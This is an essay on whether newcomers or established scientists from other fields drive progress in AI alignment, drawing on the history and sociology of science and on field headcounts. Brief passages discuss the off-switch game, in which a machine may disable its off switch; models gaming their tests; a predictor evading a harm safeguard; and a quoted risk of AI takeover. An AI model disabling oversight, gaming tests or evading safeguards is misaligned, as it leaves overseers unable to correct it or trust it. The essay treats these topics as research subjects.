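# Do established scientists or newcomers drive progress in a young research field?

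## Who counts as a newcomer and who as a convert

A scientific field gains researchers by training people who start their careers in it and by attracting scientists with a record in another field. Historians, sociologists and economists of science have long argued about which group does more for a field in its early years, and most of their evidence comes from large, settled sciences. The question now matters in practice for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The field is small, its funders are recruiting hard, and its members disagree about what a solution would look like.

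In AI safety, a funder can train many beginners or bring in a few established scientists for the same money. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, funds both and publishes what it pays. Its four-month research fellowship is open to people regardless of previous experience. Fellows receive $3,850 a week, and Anthropic adds about $15,000 a month for each fellow's computing. In autumn 2026 it also advertised a residency for professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and senior engineers who want to move into AI safety. The residency lasts between six weeks and six months, requires no background in machine learning, and pays an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000.

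Twenty fellows on four-month terms cost about $1.3 million in stipends, which would pay eight to eleven residents for the same four months, or about three for a full year. For short stays, the gap narrows when computing is included. If a resident's experiments cost as much to run as a fellow's, the $2.5 million total for twenty fellows would cover eleven to fourteen residents for four months. By contrast, a professor who changes fields permanently may need years of salary and a team. Both programmes also take up mentors' time, which may be scarcer than money.

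### Two meanings of "new"

A scientist can be new to research or new to a particular field. A physics professor in the first month of alignment work is new to the field but not to research. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, credited the great breaks in science to people either very young or very new to their field, who are two different kinds of newcomer. Separating years in research from years in the field gives four groups.

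| Group | Years in research | Years in this field | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | Few or none | Few or none | A graduate on a first research fellowship |
| Convert | Many | Few or none | Max Tegmark, when a career in cosmology gave way to AI |
| Junior insider | Few | Few, but the whole career | A researcher three years past that first fellowship |
| Incumbent | Many | Many | Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic |

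"Outsider" covers the first two rows and means anyone with no earlier work in the field. Tegmark had a long record in physics before moving into interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a headcount of the field, lists a Tegmark group among the interpretability teams. Hubinger, who heads the Alignment Stress-Testing team at Anthropic, came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field.

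A young field can have junior insiders, people who are new to research but have been in the field longer than most of their colleagues. Nobody can have more years in a field than in research, so this category would hardly be needed in chemistry. But only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing the risks of advanced AI in 2017, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Someone with five years in alignment and no earlier research is therefore a junior insider, and may already be supervising others.

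Real careers don't always fit these categories. Anthropic notes in its case for the residency that many senior people in machine learning started out as physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists or software engineers. Some of them had published for a decade before they moved, while others left after a doctorate and two papers, which is barely a research record. A software engineer with fifteen years in industry has no research record and so counts as a newcomer, however senior the job. The residency admits such engineers alongside professors, so its intake will mix two of the four groups, and anyone who later compares "senior" with "junior" entrants will have to separate the two groups.

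### A field without a paradigm

People inside and outside alignment often call it pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its researchers do not yet agree on the questions or on what counts as an answer. The term goes back to Kuhn, who in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) used "paradigm" for the shared questions, methods and model solutions that guide a field's ordinary work. A student of mechanics, for example, learns the pendulum and the inclined plane, then treats new problems as variations on them. Kuhn's example of a field with no paradigm was the study of light before Newton. Several schools disagreed about what light was, and each relied on the observations that suited its view. Authors tended to start the subject from scratch.

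*Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* catalogues the field's research agendas (connected programmes of questions and methods), and one of its compilers recalls hearing this same warning when entering the field. The compilers also concede that their categories overlap substantially.

A dispute from June 2026 shows how deeply people disagree about who works on AI alignment. *PSA*, a forum post by two AI safety researchers, argued that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. It listed only the Alignment Research Center, which pursues an approach from the researcher Paul Christiano; probably one newly announced organisation; parts of Google DeepMind; and some scattered academics and independent researchers. One commenter estimated that a few hundred people do "direct alignment work".

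The two sides mostly agreed about who was doing what. The reply counted people who make today's models more honest or easier to supervise, because many of their techniques will probably still matter for much stronger systems. Another commenter, explaining the post's reasoning without fully endorsing it, suggested that methods for today's models tend to work because those models are weak. If that is right, most of those few hundred people are working on a related but different problem. Nobody in the thread could point to a result that would settle the question.

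The label fits some parts of alignment better than others. Much interpretability research borrows its methods and standards of evidence from machine learning, where replicating an experiment settles many arguments. Such work can look like ordinary science from week to week, but there is no general agreement that its results bear on the larger problem.

### What progress could mean

Whether newcomers or converts "drive progress" depends on how one measures progress, and a field in this state makes every measure worse.

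Most of the large studies use citations, often by counting "hit papers", the 5% most cited in their field and year. In a settled science, citations partly reflect quality because the people citing share standards. Without shared standards, a citation count mostly reflects how many people belong to a given school, so a crowded agenda will outscore a better one with four researchers. Citations also miss a good deal of alignment research, which appears as forum posts, company reports and workshop papers. These errors may favour converts, who already have readers when they enter the field. Publication rates are even less informative. Anthropic reports that over 65% of its fellows have published work from their fellowship, but a paper can be competent without leading to further progress.

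New research agendas come closer to what a pre-paradigmatic field needs, but it is hard to decide which agendas are new. Some alignment researchers treat "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, as an agenda of its own. Others see it as a new version of scalable oversight, the older project of supervising systems that outperform their supervisors. The number of new ideas in recent years can therefore range from a few to dozens, depending on how finely one divides the agendas.

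Solved problems would be the best measure of progress if people agreed on which problems count. Mathematicians can check a proof. But if a team stops a current model from gaming its tests, one alignment researcher will call that a partial solution, and another will say the real problem is unchanged.

Even people who agree on a list of achievements may weigh them differently. The essay *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* compares universities with the safety community that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. A commenter pointed out that the essay credits academia with nine safety-relevant achievements over two decades, then mentions two from the effective altruist side in a single year that seem more important. A simple count favours the academics, but the field has no agreed way to decide whether the two matter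 more than the nine. This disagreement over weighting is close to the whole dispute about converts, since the academics in such a comparison are mostly people with established records in neighbouring subjects.

New organisations are the easiest thing to count, but their number measures effort and shows little about knowledge. The 2025 headcount covers 70 technical organisations, from one-person operations to the UK government's AI Security Institute with 50 staff. It includes both research teams and MATS and Constellation, which mostly train or house researchers. The count can also miss converts. A professor who turns an existing ten-person laboratory towards alignment has not founded an organisation, so the professor is counted only if whoever keeps the list thinks to add the laboratory under the professor's name.

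### How big the field is

The most widely used figures come from one person's lists. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) put technical AI safety at about 300 full-time researchers. The September 2025 update raised that to about 600, with another 500 people in governance, policy and advocacy. "AI safety" here is broader than alignment and includes security, tests for dangerous abilities and defences against misuse.

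For each organisation, the compiler looked at the staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published output, then made an intuitive guess at staff numbers. A curve fitted to the results gives growth of 21% a year in technical staff and 24% in technical organisations. At 21% a year, a field doubles in a little under four years, so about half of its members have been in it for less than that, and more than half if some people leave. This fits the complaint by 80,000 Hours that the field has many early-career people and few experienced managers.

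Both growth figures are somewhat doubtful. Going from 300 to 600 in three years implies growth of about 26% a year, but part of the increase comes from the newer list including organisations that the older one missed. The fitted 21% probably understates growth since the early years, because the compiler overcounted those years by assuming that every organisation had its present staff from the day it opened. The model therefore counts Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers from 2010. One reader who was around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people did this kind of research then, against roughly 50 in the model, and the compiler agreed that 50 was too high.

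The total may also be too low. Another reader noticed that each revision raises the numbers for past years, and inferred that the true total is probably 50 to 100% higher than the current one. That would put technical staff in 2025 between 900 and 1,200. The compiler replied that the change in staffing assumptions explains some of the upward revision, which is fair, but it doesn't account for the missing organisations.

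Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support the field, estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. That is more than three times the field's technical staff in 2025, though many fellows will not stay. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of those accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, based on a language model's classification of titles and abstracts. Of 954 such papers from 2026, only about 150 had a detectable link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. The classification used a generous definition of safety and the search missed some links, but the gap between 954 and 150 is too wide for these flaws to explain.

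Most people now publishing on safety are probably not included in any headcount. In a 2024 forum thread, *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, the compiler of the headcounts guessed that academic safety work had grown faster than the new organisations. A graduate who joins a dedicated safety organisation is counted at once, while an established professor who adds a safety project to an existing programme usually is not. The headcounts therefore understate the share of converts.

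### Where the views part

Some people think newcomers matter most, because they have not absorbed another field's habits and can raise questions that established researchers no longer ask. Others would recruit converts, arguing that judgment about which problems deserve work takes years to learn and carries over between subjects. Anthropic gives this as the main reason for its residency. Sceptics of both views argue that past achievements are a poor guide to who will do original work on an unsettled problem, so a funder should judge candidates on something else.

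Much of this disagreement is about facts. Advocates of newcomers and advocates of converts disagree about how much skill carries over when a scientist changes fields, and about whether leading scientists make room for outsiders or keep them away. Sceptics also worry about prestige recruiting, the practice of choosing people by visible honours such as prizes, famous employers or citation counts. It may bring in fresh ideas, or it may reward people who already resemble the field's founders. The three camps also make different assumptions about how many years a beginner needs to become able to lead a group.

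## The case for newcomers

The best-known argument for newcomers comes from the physicist Max Planck. He wrote in his scientific autobiography that a new truth triumphs not by convincing its opponents but because "its opponents eventually die, and a new generation ..." knowing it from the start. In his account, older scientists rarely change sides. Sociologists call this Planck's principle. If it holds, a funder who wants better ideas to take root in a young field should spend little on persuading professors and much more on training newcomers, who have no old views to give up.

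While Planck described how ideas spread, Kuhn made a claim about who comes up with them. He wrote in *Structure* that the people who invent a new paradigm have almost always been "either very young or very new to the field whose paradigm they change". He reasoned that past practice has not yet tied them to the old rules, so they notice sooner when the rules stop working. In a footnote, he conceded that the point about youth was close to a cliché and badly needed systematic study.

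Kuhn's claim also covers scientists who switch fields, since his reason applies equally to a fifty-year-old arriving from another science. One of his own examples is John Dalton, a meteorologist in his late thirties when he worked out the atomic theory that reorganised chemistry. So the claim favours outsiders over incumbents, but gives a funder no reason to prefer a graduate to a professor from another department. Planck was neither young nor new to the field when he proposed the equation that led to quantum theory. He was 42, as a contributor to Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014) recalls, and had worked on heat for two decades.

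Some recent evidence suggests that being new to a field matters more than being young. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) sorted scientists by how widely they moved between fields. Those who kept entering unfamiliar fields stayed innovative throughout their careers, while specialists showed the usual decline. Moving may not be the cause, since inventive people may feel freer to move. The finding about habitual movers also may not apply to a professor who changes fields once.

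### Why inexperience might help

Writers on this subject tend to run several explanations together, though they predict different things.

Sunk investment is the most concrete argument. An established scientist has spent years mastering particular methods and, in the laboratory sciences, has often bought equipment and hired staff for them. The physicist Paul Ginsparg said in Nature News' *Young scientists lead the way on fresh ideas* (2015) that a biomedical laboratory might need a couple of years to learn a new set of ideas and retool. A graduate student has to learn some method anyway, so learning the new one takes little more effort than learning the old. *Beginner's Charm* (2025) describes a mental version of this problem, in which experienced people become attached to what they know and struggle to "unlearn" what their field assumes. This argument counts mainly against incumbents, since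 a convert from another field leaves the old laboratory behind, though perhaps not the old assumptions. Alignment's incumbents also have less past work to abandon than most, because about half the field has been in it for under four years.

Newcomers may also benefit from having little reputation to protect. *On the Process of Becoming a Great Scientist* (2008) gives the example of Einstein, who did his best work as an unknown patent clerk, with no established career to risk and no party line to follow. It suggests that his later decline may owe more to eminence than to age. According to Steimer (2026), in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, compares famous scholars to ageing musicians whose fans want the old hits. But reputation can also protect people. A tenured professor survives a failed project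 more easily than a doctoral student does, so for very risky ideas reputation could favour established scientists.

Newcomers may also be more willing to try recent ideas. They have just learned the latest work in training, have no committee duties, and may not know how often new ideas fail. Packalen and Bhattacharya (2015) report in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* that James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, suggested that knowing too much "kills" a scientist. This explanation overlaps with the others, because someone with no laboratory or reputation to protect would also experiment more freely, but it is the easiest of them to measure.

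### Who accepted Darwin and moving continents

David Hull and his colleagues Tessner and Diamond tested Planck's principle in 1978 by studying how scientists received Darwin's theory of evolution. Darwin had complained that older naturalists were especially unreceptive. According to the medical humanities journal *Hektoen International*, the study followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859, when *On the Origin of Species* appeared, to 1869. Age explained less than 10% of the variation in acceptance. The minority who still rejected the theory after 1869 were on average almost ten years older than those who had accepted it. Among the large majority who accepted it within the decade, age made no difference to how quickly they did so.

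Because that result is mixed, writers can cite the study both for and against Planck. A 1995 re-analysis by Levin, Stephan and Walker weakened it further, finding that the link with age was small and statistically insignificant. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), a study of what happens to a field after a leading scientist dies, concludes that the idea that established scientists are slower to accept new paradigms has had little support whenever it has been tested.

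Planck's own experience is a poor example of his principle. The remark grew out of his youthful struggle to win recognition for his work on the second law of thermodynamics, which he achieved in little more than ten years. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading opponent, was only five years older than Planck. Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped persuade physicists, was fourteen years older.

The history of plate tectonics, the theory that the earth's crust consists of slowly moving plates, contradicts Planck's principle. The sociologist Peter Messeri (1988) used the publications of 96 North American earth scientists to find the year each began working on the assumption that continents move. Those who had done so by 1963, when most of the profession still thought the idea absurd, were on average nineteen career years *older* than those who had not. In 1964 the gap was twenty-three years. It narrowed and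 then reversed after 1966, when new measurements from the sea floor and earthquakes persuaded most geologists.

Messeri attributes this to the professional risk of backing a heresy, which senior scientists can better withstand. Once an idea becomes respectable, younger scientists take it up faster. Lavoisier's oxygen theory spread in a similar way. The first chemists to adopt it were middle-aged men close to him, and younger chemists became the quicker adopters only after about 1785.

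I would not lean too hard on geology alone.

Packalen and Bhattacharya list three studies of how geologists took up the idea. Older scientists were slower to adopt it in one study and quicker in Messeri's, while age made no difference in the third. Messeri's study had few early adopters. All these histories also concern theories that won, so the data leave out any good idea that senior scientists permanently suppressed.

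The results apply only partly to alignment. Older geologists changed their minds because they and their students agreed on what a measurement of the sea floor meant. Azoulay and colleagues similarly argue that scientists do themselves great harm by ignoring a paradigm shift once it has emerged. Alignment has had no result of that kind, so its senior people could hold on to a mistaken approach for much longer with little harm to themselves.

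### Who tries new ideas first

The economists Packalen and Bhattacharya studied which biomedical papers build on new ideas, which is different from studying who accepts a theory. They used the MEDLINE index of more than 20 million articles. Their program listed every word and every two- or three-word phrase in the titles and abstracts, and noted the year each first appeared. For each year they kept the 100 new terms that later became most common, such as "polymerase chain reaction", the DNA-copying technique, which entered the index in 1986. They counted a paper as trying out a new idea if its newest such term put it among the most up-to-date 20% of papers published that year.

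They then compared papers by the first author's career age, the number of years since that person's first publication. The main analysis covers 6.4 million papers from 1980 to 2008 and compares each paper only with others from the same year that have the same number of authors.

| Career age of first author | Papers trying new ideas | Gap to years 31–40, all scientists | Gap to years 31–40, within one person's career |
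|---|---|---|---|
| First year of publishing | 17.8% | 2.7 points | 0.8 points |
| Years 1–10 | 22.1% | 7.0 points | 1.1 points |
| Years 11–20 | 18.7% | 3.6 points | 0.1 points |
| Years 21–30 | 16.1% | 1.0 point | −0.2 points |
| Years 31–40 | 15.1% | – | – |

The third column shows the result that made the news. Scientists in the first decade of their careers are almost 50% more likely to try a new idea than those in their fourth. The gap remains among papers in the same journal, where it is 4.5 points.

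The last column matters more for the argument about newcomers. When Packalen and Bhattacharya compared each scientist's early papers with the same person's later ones, the gap fell from 7.0 points to 1.1 with an adjustment for team size, and from 7.8 to 2.6 without it. So only a sixth to a third of the gap reflects individuals changing over their careers. Most of it arises because different people write first-author papers at each stage. Many who write them in their twenties leave research or become supervisors, and those still writing them thirty years later were probably less drawn to new ideas from the beginning.

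This roughly limits how much sunk investment and reputation can explain, since both build up over a career. In biomedicine, their combined effect on a scientist's readiness to try new ideas can hardly be much more than one to three points, unless something else that comes with seniority, such as money or job security, offsets it.

The measure captures researchers' willingness to take up ideas, including other people's, but not their ability to invent them. Ginsparg also wondered whether established researchers fit new ideas into existing frameworks and mention them deeper in the paper, where a search of abstracts would miss them.

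Authors in their first year tried new ideas less often than those slightly later in their careers, and among solo authors the rate rose for the first 10 to 15 years of a career. In teams, the rate was highest when the first author was in the first decade of a career and the last author, usually the supervisor, had 11 to 25 years' experience. These pairs tried new ideas in 23.3% of papers, compared with 18.1% when both were in their first decade and 15.8% when both had more than 25 years' experience.

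Young teams seem to try plenty of new things, and an experienced partner may help them pick the ones that will last. Packalen and Bhattacharya repeated the team analysis with a stricter bar, the newest 5% of papers. On the list of 100 eventual successes a year, the mixed pairs still beat the all-young pairs, 6.0% to 4.7%. When they widened the list to 10,000 terms a year, most of which never became nearly as common, the all-young pairs came out slightly ahead, 5.8% to 5.5%. In the journal version, Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019) again reported that both youth and working with an experienced researcher matter.

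### Does youth disrupt?

Haochuan Cui, Evans and two colleagues reported in *Science* in May 2026, from the records of 12.5 million scientists, that as researchers age they get better at linking previously unconnected work but produce less that displaces established ideas. Steimer also describes a "nostalgia effect", in which the average age of the works a scientist cites rises by about a month for every year of career. *Beginner's Charm* likewise found that teams with more first-time authors write more disruptive papers.

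Both rest on a score computed from citations. The score is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, minus the number that cite both, divided by the total, which also includes papers citing only the references. A high score is supposed to mean that the paper has replaced what came before. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object that just three later papers can produce a positive score. If two cite the paper but none of its references and one cites both, the score is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. They also plotted the study's own data by country and found Iraq and Nigeria at the top, with 57.5% and 56% of papers counted as disruptive, compared with 26.9% for China. Scientists in the three countries have almost identical average career ages, so youth cannot explain the gap.

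Comparisons between countries are probably the hardest test for such a score. A fall in the score within one field and one country could still be meaningful, but it could also occur because young authors cite differently. Packalen and Bhattacharya avoided citations for that reason, and their smaller claim is safer to rely on.

Cheng and Weinberg (2024), in *Old and Connected versus Young and Creative*, found that young scientists are more open to new ideas, but that a newcomer's good idea reaches mainly other young people. Mid-career innovators are closer to the centre of scientific networks, and their ideas spread the most overall.

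The argument from reputation is the weakest, since the first scientists to accept that continents move had the most reputation to lose. Sunk investment probably has a small effect. The best-supported argument is that early-career scientists in general are more willing to try recent ideas. Older scientists accept new ideas almost as readily but are less likely to be the first to try them, at least when the idea is a new tool such as a way of copying DNA. When an idea contradicts the field's accepted views, older scientists may be the first to take it up.

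Much of the daily work in alignment resembles the biomedical case, because new models and new techniques for studying them arrive every few months and need to be tried. That favours newcomers, provided they have supervisors. But fellows in training now far outnumber the technical staff who could supervise them, and many of those staff are junior themselves, so many alignment teams will have only young members.

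## The case for recruiting established scientists

Young teams need experienced supervisors, and it takes longer to become one than it did a century ago. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, attributes this to what he calls the burden of knowledge. Every generation starts from nothing, so as a field advances, researchers have more to learn before they can add anything. They can study for longer, which shortens their working lives, or specialize more narrowly, which leaves them dependent on colleagues for everything outside their specialty.

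Jones (2009), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, looked for these effects in a large set of records on individual inventors. Over time, inventors were older at their first invention, more specialised, and more likely to work in teams. Across fields, inventors with more to learn also specialised more and relied more on teams, but they were hardly any older at their first invention. People seem to train for about as long in any field, and so master a smaller share of a field when there is more to learn.

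Jones (2008), in *Age and Great Invention*, found the same shift among Nobel Prize winners and great inventors, who now do their best work later in life than their predecessors did a century ago. In an earlier version of the study, the rise was about six years over the twentieth century. The change closely follows the age at which people finish their doctorates.

Advocates of recruiting established scientists can argue that they have less to learn. A newcomer to alignment has to learn how to do research, then machine learning or mathematics, then alignment itself, while an established machine learning researcher only has to learn alignment.

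But the argument applies to fewer people than it seems to. Alignment has little settled knowledge of its own, so most of what its researchers must learn comes from neighbouring subjects, and a distinguished chemist would have to learn much of it from scratch. Jones also found that great innovators had not become more productive after middle age to make up for their later start. Taken literally, his results favour mid-career researchers over laureates. His inventors mostly built on what they already knew, so the results leave open whether expertise carries over to a new field. Research on the pivot penalty (the fall in a work's average impact as its author moves further from earlier work) addresses that question.

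### Status, jobs and students

Established scientists also bring standing. The sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, treat a new school of thought much as other sociologists treat a political movement. They define it as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. From a range of historical cases, including failures, they drew four propositions, which Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) lays out:

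- A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars have complaints about the dominant ideas of the day.
- It is more likely to succeed when it can get key resources, such as jobs and research money.
- It is more likely to succeed when its members have access to laboratories, conferences and departments, where they can win recruits.
- Its success depends on members presenting its ideas in terms that speak to the concerns of the people they want to persuade.

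Frickel and Gross mention status only in their first proposition, which is about how movements begin. They give the same reason that Messeri gave for the geologists, that secure older scholars are in the best position to risk breaking with the mainstream. Senior people affect a movement's success through what they control, such as posts and doctoral places. According to *R5* (2023), a set of reading notes on the article, Frickel and Gross expect younger leaders in movements that stay within academia and older ones in movements with ties to a political cause. Work on AI risk has become political, so on their account it should need older leaders.

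The theory is a limited guide for funders because Frickel and Gross define success as followers, prestige and institutional stability, and deliberately leave aside whether the ideas are true. Good organisation can also help a bad idea spread. In an interview, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), Frickel said that winning ideas are the ones whose champions organise support for them, and gave the campaign against climate science as an example of effective organisation.

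The evidence is also thin. Frickel conceded in the interview that case studies reveal little about the broader conditions that produce movements, and he wanted comparisons across many fields. Understanding Society would call the propositions generalisations rather than a general theory. One of the article's own examples favours outsiders without status. Women and African-American scholars who entered urban studies in the 1960s found that its accepted wisdom did not match their experience, and their arrival helped new movements form.

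### What advocates want alignment to do

In 2026 one proposal urged AI safety organisations to stop waiting for mid-career people to apply and to seek them out by track record. Its model was an event whose organisers used competition results to find the best debaters of the past decade, invited them directly, gave them some reading and two days of talks, and helped those who were interested apply for jobs. The proposal would also give a grant to anyone who decides to change careers and match them with advisers or a co-founder. The argument against relying on fellowships is that few people with an established career will resign and take a large pay cut for a three-month programme with no job at the end.

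The proposal includes the question of whether the same method would work for mathematicians and physicists, but it is mostly about jobs in communications, operations and management. A good record in those jobs probably does predict success in a new organisation. It's harder to say what record would predict a good idea about alignment, and the proposal doesn't cover this.

One university researcher, whose own students had moved into interpretability, argued that alignment research could not grow by several orders of magnitude without academics and students from computer science, mathematics and physics. The researcher reasoned that they would publish something anyway, so they might as well publish on safety, but acknowledged that they would come because the problems were interesting or the work carried status, and would drift towards topics that also make AI more capable.

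Success on this scale would also weaken the founding community's hold on the field. Many early alignment researchers gathered around the forum LessWrong, where some people think researchers should withhold results that could speed up AI development. Professors who need publications are unlikely to agree. The researcher listed this loss of control as a consequence but still favoured aggressive recruitment. Weakening the founders' norms would make it easier to challenge their view of the problem, but harder to keep a dangerous result quiet.

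Some advocates also argue that every researcher who leaves mainstream AI for safety slows mainstream AI down. A critic of one such plan pointed out that this second benefit is tiny if each doubling of a field's effort yields the same amount of progress. Suppose 100,000 people work on making AI more capable and 1,000 work on safety. Moving one person then adds 0.1% to the safety effort and takes only 0.001% from the capabilities effort, so the case for recruiting established scientists has to rest on what they contribute to safety.

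### What Russell, Bengio and Hinton did

Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are the most prominent scientists to have turned to AI risk. All three were already AI researchers, so they had less to learn than scientists from other fields would.

Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, began warning publicly about advanced AI in 2014 and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. His research starts from the idea that a machine should be uncertain about what people want and should learn it from their behaviour. With his student Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues, he analysed a small example called the off-switch game. A machine can take an action, switch itself off, or wait and let its user decide. The action is worth *u* to the user, but the machine does not know *u*. If the user permits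 only helpful actions, waiting is worth the average of max(*u*, 0), which is never less than the value of acting or of switching off. For example, if *u* is equally likely to be 3 or −1, acting is worth 1 on average, switching off 0, and waiting 1.5, so the machine has a reason not to disable its off switch.

The advantage disappears once the machine is certain of *u*, and a user who makes mistakes can reverse it. Today's large models also don't store their goals in the tidy form the game assumes. Even so, this counts as progress by the standards of a young field. Russell's group posed a new question and proved a result that others could check and challenge, and several of his students went on to careers in the area.

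Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, is the world's most cited computer scientist. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he admits that he used to minimise colleagues' warnings, which he attributes to motivated reasoning about his life's work. ChatGPT changed his mind, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that he turned to building an alternative when companies ignored the letter. That work began in spring 2024 and became the non-profit LawZero.

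LawZero aims to build "Scientist AI", a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how it would work. The training data record most sources as claims someone made, not as facts, so that the model treats human wishes and opinions as evidence to explain and does not copy them. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. A separate safeguard withholds any answer that the model estimates would raise the risk of harm too much.

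The paper proves that, under its assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To get past the safeguard, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns are rare among the models that training could start from, and nothing in the training rewards them. But Bengio and his colleagues specify only what a method for sorting claims from facts must achieve, and do not supply a finished one. Their guarantee also does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, or ensure that a larger system containing the predictor is safe.

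Bengio has produced a research agenda and a conditional theorem, but no working system yet. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027. The agenda does challenge accepted practice. It rejects reinforcement learning from human feedback, the widely used method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, because that method rewards a model for its effect on the people rating it. It also reworks the older idea of an "oracle" that only answers questions. Earlier researchers mostly asked how to contain a finished superintelligence, while Bengio's team wants to train one that never develops preferences.

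LawZero also runs ordinary experiments. Its *Research* page describes one in which researchers disturbed language models' internal signals while the models processed a particular sentence, then asked them which sentence it was. The models could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. Bengio is one of the study's six authors and had the supervisory role that Packalen and Bhattacharya found so productive in biomedicine.

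Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and since then he has contributed mainly by warning the public. He now hosts an annual series of public lectures in Toronto. The 2026 lecturer was the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*). Christiano said on the first evening that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Wells 2026, *Driverless*).

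None of this is research progress in itself, and Hinton has not built a research programme around the problem. But it is close to what Frickel and Gross describe, because an eminent scientist brought an audience to an incumbent whose ideas were already well developed. Nobody has measured how many researchers entered the field because of Hinton, and any estimate would have to separate his influence from that of ChatGPT, which appeared a few months before he left Google.

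### What a famous name can raise

The resources argument looks strongest in Bengio's case. His nonprofit, LawZero, opened in June 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). At Anthropic's rates, including computing, the same money would have paid for about 240 four-month fellowships. Some of LawZero's funding came from donors who already supported AI safety, including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, so part of it may otherwise have gone to other safety projects.

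LawZero's next funding round is better evidence. In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to it (LawZero, 2026). Governments are unlikely to have offered that much to a group of recent graduates, or to most incumbents. The money will pay for an office in Berlin and a Canadian computing partnership (Soltys, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). Patriquin reports that LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and that its co-president could see it reaching 100 within a year. Many of those jobs could go to newcomers, so a famous convert can also create places for beginners. But a funder can learn little from one convert's success in raising money about the next twenty, who will mostly be less famous.

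### How much a convert has to learn

The 2026 proposal assumes that a mid-career professional can learn enough about AI safety from a week's reading and a weekend workshop. One reader objected that people can pick up a shallow version of the field's competing views in that time, but most need help to see the problem as another camp sees it. Several senior staff at AI safety organisations, interviewed for a different project, were more hopeful, saying that a competent senior professional could gain a working knowledge of the field within weeks, while professional judgment takes years to acquire. They were talking about operations and management, where a week or two of reading may well be enough to start.

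The objection is correct for research, and Bengio's timetable supports it. He changed his mind in early 2023, began building an alternative about a year later, and published the formal safety argument in mid-2026. The process took more than three years, even for a leading expert in the closest neighbouring field. He had already heard the arguments from colleagues for years but, by his own account, did not want to believe them. Critics of mass recruitment similarly point out that some other prominent AI researchers have spent dozens of hours on the arguments and remain unconvinced.

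Advocates can accept all this and reply that a newcomer also needs years to understand the hard problems, and has to learn how to do research at the same time. Converts can fill the gaps in their knowledge by working with people who know the field, which is how Jones expects specialists to cope. Bengio's co-authors on the safety paper include Michael Cohen of Berkeley, and the paper cites Cohen's earlier work on the dangers of goal-directed AI. But alignment has few people like Cohen, and any who join a convert's team will have less time to supervise newcomers.

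## The case against choosing people by past achievements

Supporters of newcomers and of converts both assume that a funder can spot promising people from their careers so far. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks funders can't learn much from either a short career or a distinguished one. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists 43 reasons to expect that the first AI far more capable than people will kill everyone. Most are technical, but points 38 to 41 are about who could solve the problem.

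### What a record of genius leaves out

Yudkowsky argues that people in AI safety mostly choose problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper, and that they could not recognise real progress if somebody made it. He concludes that another billion dollars would buy mostly noise.

Yudkowsky then considers paying "legible geniuses", people whose brilliance anyone can verify, $5 million each to work on alignment. That is at least ten times the full annual rate of Anthropic's residency. He expects little from them, mainly because they proved themselves in fields with quick, clear feedback. A mathematician's proof either holds or fails, and contests with clear scoring give results even faster. People who excel under those conditions may do worse in alignment, where a researcher can spend two years on an idea without learning whether it was any good. Yudkowsky says only that they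 "might not" do equally great work, and evidence could settle that claim.

He adds that such people picked a field where their talent would show, even if the world needed it elsewhere. This is his weakest argument. Most people choose a subject in their teens, for all sorts of reasons, and a mathematician who gives up a professorship to work on a problem where nobody can confirm success has shown the opposite preference.

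Yudkowsky also thinks that very few people can see for themselves where a plan will fail. He admits that he doesn't know what this ability consists of or how to teach it. If it is that rare, few eminent scientists or graduates have it, which is a reason to try out many people cheaply rather than spend a lot on a few.

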